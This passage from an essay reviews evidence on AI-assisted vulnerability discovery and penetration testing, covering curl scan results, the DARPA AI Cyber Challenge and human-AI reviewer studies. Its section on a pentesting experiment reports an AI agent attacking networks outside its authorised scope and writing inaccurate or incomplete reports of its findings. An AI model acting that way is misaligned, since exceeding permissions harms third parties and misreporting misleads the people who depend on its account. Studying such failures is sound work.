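But AddressSanitizer can't detect the recruitment site's missing permission check, because that flaw neither crashes the program nor misuses memory. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work for such flaws, which they call logic bugs. They still found many, including ways to log in without a password, so their preference for memory errors didn't exclude everything else. But if an auditor must confirm every finding with such a tool, the report will omit whole types of threat, however complete the initial list was.

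Mozilla also uses crash symptoms to rate severity. It treats certain memory errors as serious without checking whether an attacker could exploit them, which saves time and avoids dismissing a dangerous bug too early. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity.

Confirmation helps only when an agent triggers the error. Cloudflare saw more false positives in projects written in languages that allow memory errors, which seems to contradict Anthropic's experience. The two results are compatible, because a reader finds more to suspect in such code, and Anthropic's perfect scores count only bugs that the tool had confirmed. Cloudflare tunes its system to over-report, then has a second agent, with a different prompt and model, try to disprove each finding.

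### What maintainers made of the reports

A program's maintainers are often the best judges of whether a report matters. Stenberg (2026), who leads the development of curl, gives a detailed example in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Curl is a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him.

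The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three of the others were false positives about documented behaviour, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs in all, very few of them false alarms. Other AI tools, including Codex Security, had led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months, so the bugs that were easy to find had already been fixed.

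The report began by stating that curl was among the most audited programs of its kind and that new flaws in its most heavily used parts were unlikely, then reported none in those parts. Stenberg thinks this was correct, and he may well be right. But the same result could come from an auditor looking less carefully because they expected to find nothing. The scan also looked for variants of curl's past vulnerabilities. Stenberg says AI tools find new instances of known kinds of error, but he hasn't seen one report a new kind.

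By autumn, Anthropic was offering a standalone service that scans important open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published in November 2026, describes the first batch of 45 reported vulnerabilities. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the flaw it warned about.

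Precision is therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real problem does. The team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which explains some of the gap. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. A longer list of places to examine wouldn't correct that low threshold for flagging.

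He also counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl during 2026 up to that point. A language that prevents memory errors would probably have avoided only 14 of them. Years of fuzzing have removed many memory errors from curl, so they will make up a larger share of the vulnerabilities in other programs. But an auditor of curl who looked mainly for memory errors would have ignored the kinds of flaw behind the other 67.

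Anthropic's wider results look better than curl's. By late May, it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and had 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic reports that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real. They confirmed the high or critical rating for 1,094 of the real flaws (about 69%) and downgraded the rest, a worse result than the 89% exact agreement in the April sample.

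Anthropic (2026) notes on its disclosure dashboard that its true positive rate counts real flaws even if they are duplicates or maintainers decline to fix them. The 2 November update lowered three of the dashboard's totals, mainly because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of others. Anthropic considers the number of fixes a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

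Schneier (2026), whose attack trees appeared earlier, is more critical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected in June that maintainers had fixed almost none of the vulnerabilities and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Anthropic says publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers. It instead publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic had the finding when it claimed to.

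Human review remains the slowest step. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, calculated that only 9.8% of the Glasswing findings had reached a maintainer after five months. Maintainers told OpenAI that they already had too many poor reports.

### Which change deserves the credit?

These searches found far more flaws than earlier ones, but several things changed at once. The models improved, companies spent much more on running them, agents began to confirm their own findings, and people or models chose the targets more carefully. Mozilla credits both more capable models and much better techniques for using them. It found 271 bugs in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla had built and tuned its own system in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model or of the choice of files.

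The best independent assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. But those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code that could still separate the best models.

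Epoch AI looked at published vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations. The number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so earlier models might have produced much of the same rise with the same funding. Epoch AI also cautions that the counts leave out flaws that companies have found but not disclosed. Overall, it thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lies mostly in fewer false positives and better judgement of severity.

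Epoch AI uses curl as evidence that earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could, but one scan by one person supports that only weakly. Stenberg received new reports of suspected flaws while he was still drafting his post, so neither the earlier tools nor Mythos Preview had found everything in the code.

Carlini and colleagues ran several models on the same list of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects, once per entry point, and recorded the worst crash each model could cause. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, more than twice as many as either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6. With the list and the number of attempts held fixed, the model made a large difference, at least for flaws that crash a program.

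That comparison can't show what listing adds. In Cloudflare's system, other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview. The narrow tasks may have helped those models, or the bugs may have been easy to find. Cloudflare's account doesn't give enough detail to decide.

Counts of discoveries also don't show what share of the existing vulnerabilities a search found. Nobody knows how many Firefox contained before April, so 271 could be most of them or a small fraction. Mozilla says it hasn't found them all. The counts also don't separate flaws in the areas the brief emphasized from flaws elsewhere, so they can't show whether any of these searches looked beyond its framing.

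### A contest with planted flaws

Recall, the share of known flaws found, can be measured in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, because the organisers planted most of the flaws. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws in real open-source software without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and fixed 43. DARPA had first given the total as 70, which would have made recall 77%, so even a count of planted flaws needs checking.

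Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the contest afterwards and ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software under favourable conditions. It found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of that advantage. In 15 of those 22 cases, however, the task had asked the system to examine a recent code change, which already directed it close to the flaw.

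Teams missed some flaws because of how they confirmed findings. One flaw involved a number growing too large for its storage, which AddressSanitizer doesn't detect but another tool does. Only one of the seven teams handled that flaw successfully. Other failures had mundane causes, such as running out of disk space. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, largely because its system kept working after its closest rivals' systems had stopped. Zhang and colleagues call it "inherently difficult" to attribute a result to any single technique, even with access to the teams' code and the contest's records.

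The contest allows a rough comparison between systems that made a list and systems that didn't. Of the seven teams, four had their systems identify and filter suspected bugs before trying to prove them, two skipped that step, and one used its list only for writing fixes. The Java scores are the fairest to compare because the organisers released nearly all the Java flaws early, when most systems were still running.

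| Team | Listed suspected bugs before proving them | Points for finding Java flaws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theori | Yes | 31.6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Yes | 29.7 |
| Team Atlanta | Yes | 27.0 |
| Trail of Bits | No | 21.3 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | No | 21.1 |
| Shellphish | Yes | 16.5 |
| Lacrosse | Only for fixes | 0.0 |

The top three teams all made a list of suspected bugs, but so did Shellphish, which placed below both teams that didn't. The systems differed in dozens of other ways. For instance, 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing and used language models only to assist it. A list of suspected bugs also differs from a list of the attack surface, because the system has already judged the code before it adds an item.

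The contest couldn't test whether AI systems can list an attack surface, because the organisers supplied the entry points. Each scored project came with small test programs that pass input to its code, 301 of them across 24 repositories. Five projects without such programs didn't count towards the scores. Teams also had to prove each flaw with an input that caused an error the contest could detect, such as a crash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests have the systems write the test programs, which would require them to work out where an attacker's data could enter.

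## Do people and AI together look beyond what either would examine alone?

The systems in DARPA's contest had to work without human help, but most security testers who use AI still work alongside it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Of the 159 who had used AI for this in the past year, 87% said it still needed some human intervention.

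Pairing a person with a model could widen an audit, because the two may miss different things. It could also narrow the audit if the person starts to check only what the model checks.

### Eight hours on the same network

Yu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 40 testers. They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair access to an AI system, Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The other member could not use AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of the same network.

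Testers received only a starting address and a description of what they were allowed to test. The network had an outer zone with services open to outsiders, and three internal zones that testers could reach only by first breaking through the outer one. They had to find the machines and services themselves, so deciding where to look was a large part of the job.

The researchers varied only AI access. They did not compare testers who listed the attack surface first with testers who didn't, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about enumeration-first review.

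| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average findings per tester | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Median findings per tester | 14 | 2 |
| Average high-severity or critical findings | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Testers with a finding on an internal machine | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Distinct findings across the group | 104 | 62 |
| Highest individual score, weighted by severity | 135 | 158 |

The tester with AI made more findings in 18 of the 20 pairs. The best individual score still came from someone working without it.

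Testers with AI also reported more that didn't hold up. Experts examined 411 candidate findings from them and accepted about 306 (74.5%), compared with about 112 of 139 (81%) from the others. But of the 272 extra candidates, roughly 194 were valid, so a greater willingness to flag can't explain most of the gain. (The experts also rejected candidates that merely repeated part of another finding, so these percentages probably understate precision.)

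The AI mainly helped people get into the internal network. Testers who got in made findings on about eight machines or other assets on average, with or without AI. Those who didn't get in averaged fewer than two.

### What only one group found

The two groups had 46 findings in common. Another 58 came only from testers with AI, and 16 came only from testers without it. Ten of those 16 were high severity and one was critical.

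A client who hired only the testers with AI would therefore have learned of 104 of the 120 weaknesses that people found. That is a good result, but most of the 16 missing weaknesses were serious. The AI may not have caused all of those gaps, because any two groups of 20 would differ somewhat, especially in findings that only one or two people make.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same AI system once alone, with the same time limit. It made 22 findings, more than the average tester in either group, but none on an internal machine. The catalogue of findings from all 40 testers and this run has 128 entries, which means the AI found eight things that no tester did. People alone, people with AI and the AI alone each found something the others missed.

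### Most testers with AI got in the same way

Of the 13 testers with AI who made findings on internal machines, 12 had entered through the same web application, GoFinance. Two of the three successful testers without AI had broken in through the network's gateway. No tester with AI got in that way. Only one had the AI try it, after giving it explicit instructions, and when the attempt failed, the AI got in through GoFinance instead.

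GoFinance may simply have been the easiest way in, and an attacker needs only one. But an auditor's client needs to know about every way in, because if the client repaired GoFinance without knowing about the gateway, an attacker could still use the gateway.

This kind of convergence can give separate auditors a shared frame. If two testers let the same model suggest where to go next, their misses will overlap more, as they might with a shared checklist. The totals fit this concern. Testers with AI made 2.7 times as many findings as testers without it, but only 1.7 times as many distinct ones. On average, nearly three testers with AI made each distinct finding, compared with fewer than two in the other group. Some of that overlap is unavoidable, since a group that makes more findings on one network will produce more duplicates.

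The evidence for convergence is also limited. Only three people got in without AI, too few to establish how people usually choose a route. All 20 testers with AI used the same model, so the experiment can't show whether testers using different models would have taken more varied routes.

### When people redirected the AI

All 20 testers began by handing the AI the whole task, then intervened a total of 1,131 times. The AI kept the same direction after 65% of these interventions, switched direction after 31%, and added a new direction to the existing one after 4%. It switched or added a direction after 44.5% of the interventions that specified the next step or imposed a limit, compared with 16.1% of those that did neither.

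Some of the testers' interventions changed the outcome. When one tester's AI stalled on a web application called SeaCMS, the tester sent it back to GoFinance, and from there it reached the internal network. The AI running on its own kept working on SeaCMS and never reached that network.

In two other sessions, the AI concluded that it had run out of promising attacks. One tester disagreed and asked for a broader search, and the AI then found another way to proceed and reached internal machines. The other tester accepted the AI's conclusion and stopped. A list of every service in the outer zone, showing what the AI had tried on each, might have given that tester a reason to doubt the conclusion.

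The AI also helped the tester. In one session, it noticed that the tester had misread some routing information, and the tester changed the later tests.

Testers who intervened more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This doesn't prove that intervening helped, because testers also have more decisions to make when a session gets further into a network. In 54% of interventions, the AI had paused and was waiting for an answer, and testers often responded by choosing among targets or actions it had reported. Choosing only from those options can redirect the AI without adding an idea from outside its framing.

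### Testing outside the authorised scope

Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI took at least one action against something they had no permission to test, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. Testers with AI took 505 such actions in total, and those without it took 8. Four testers accounted for 87% of the 505, but when those four and their partners are excluded, 11 of the 16 remaining testers with AI still took at least one such action, compared with 2 of the 16 without it.

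These actions exceeded the testers' authority, so they are a separate drawback of using AI and don't count as wider attention. Going out of scope also didn't reliably get a tester further. The AI on its own took 73 such actions and made no findings on internal machines.

Having a person in charge didn't stop the AI from going out of scope. In one session, the AI proposed testing a network outside the scope and the tester selected that option. The AI treated the selection as permission and continued even after recognising that the original authorisation didn't include the network. In another session, it refused to test forbidden networks but went out of scope later in the same run.

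Yu and colleagues recommend enforcing the limits with technical controls, such as blocking network traffic to unauthorised machines. An auditor could then still list an outside system, but the AI could not attack it.

### Accepting too many threats

Testers with AI also had to judge its output. All 20 used it to prepare their reports, and some of its claims were wrong. One report attributed stolen login details to the wrong machine, and another described a suspected flaw as an account takeover, though nobody had demonstrated one. The AI also left earlier results out of its reports and added them only when testers asked it to check.

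In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, a registered report, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) published their plan for an experiment before collecting the main data. The experiment tests only how well people judge threats they are given. In the pilot, 41 master's students read two scenarios, one about updating code on GitHub and one about deploying software with Kubernetes. Each scenario came with five real threats and five bogus ones, and the students selected those they thought were real. Some also received a data flow diagram, advice from GPT-3.5, or both.

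| What students had besides the scenario and threats | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| AI advice | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and AI advice | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Among students without a diagram, those with AI advice accepted 2.0 more real threats and 1.6 more bogus ones than those without advice. Among students with a diagram, those with advice accepted 2.1 more real threats and 3.9 more bogus ones. This looks much like the effect of an alarming prompt, which increases both a model's real discoveries and its false alarms. The advice seems to have made students more willing to accept threats without making them much better at recognising real ones.

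Mbaka and Tuma suggest that AI advice may help novices overlook fewer threats but also lead to more false positives. All 21 students with AI advice accepted its first answer, and only two of them had any hands-on security experience. But each group had only about ten students, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. The marking is also debatable. One threat counted as bogus because GitHub lets owners protect their code from unauthorised changes, but the owner has to set up that protection.

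In the July 2025 talk *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Mbaka (2025) reported that in the completed experiment, some extra material was no better than none, and more was no better than some. Mbaka also reported that diagrams and AI advice were equivalent, which in the registered plan referred to how useful people found them. The slides give no sample size or effect sizes, and a literature search found no full paper, so it is hard to tell whether the extra material had no effect or the experiment was too small to detect one.

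A related experiment without AI also found little benefit from diagrams. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 98 students judge real and fabricated threats. Adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference to students' judgements when they already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. Students in all these experiments judged threats from a finished list, so the results can't show whether a diagram or an AI helps people notice threats that the list omits.

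### Reviewers who start from the AI's comments

A study of code review provides better evidence about where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review small Java and Python programs containing planted problems, from duplicated code to logic errors. The developers wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by GPT-4. For the rest, they started from a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers had written this review themselves but presented it as the work of an AI.

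| Starting point | Distinct lines that reviewers commented on | Planted problems reported (median) | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 484 | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 371 | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete review | 407 | 100% | 57 minutes |

A typical reviewer commented on about as many lines with GPT-4's review as without it. But as a group, reviewers who had it covered 23% fewer distinct lines, because they tended to stay with the places GPT-4 pointed out. This is the same convergence Yu and colleagues saw, with a different task and a much older model.

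Reviewers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. They reported more issues in total, but the additional ones were mostly minor. GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted problems on average, so reviewers who started from them added few more. If a person who finds 50% and a model that finds 42% searched separately, and their misses were independent, together they would find about 71%. Their misses probably aren't independent, but the gap between 50% and 71% suggests that seeing the AI's answer first led reviewers to miss problems they would otherwise have found.

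Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that people inspect the code themselves before reading an automated review. They didn't test that order, but it fits the result in *Trusting the Tool* where a model did better when it saw the notes after reaching its own verdict. The developers wrote only 24 reviews from each starting point, and the planted problems concerned general code quality, so someone should repeat the experiment with security flaws and a current model. A better model would raise the number of problems reported, as the complete review did, but people might still neglect whatever the model left out.

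Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, saw a similar trade-off when they compared two focus groups making security decisions, one with AI and one without. The group with AI was more accurate and consistent on routine decisions, but its members' thinking was less varied and they were more inclined to defer to the AI. Because there was only one group of each kind, the difference could easily come from the participants themselves.

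People don't accept everything an AI tells them at work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 proposed code changes, in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that others were faulty, unnecessary or irrelevant. The changes also took longer to close on average. Experience probably matters too. According to Yu and colleagues, Basque and colleagues found that how much AI helped with reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) depended on the user's expertise, and that unreliable answers could cancel out the benefit.

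A team could protect its variety by keeping a few testers who don't use AI, but this may be expensive. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 20 testers without AI spent a total of 160 hours and added 16 findings to the 104 from the group with AI. Another 20 testers with AI, or the same testers with a different model, might have added as many.
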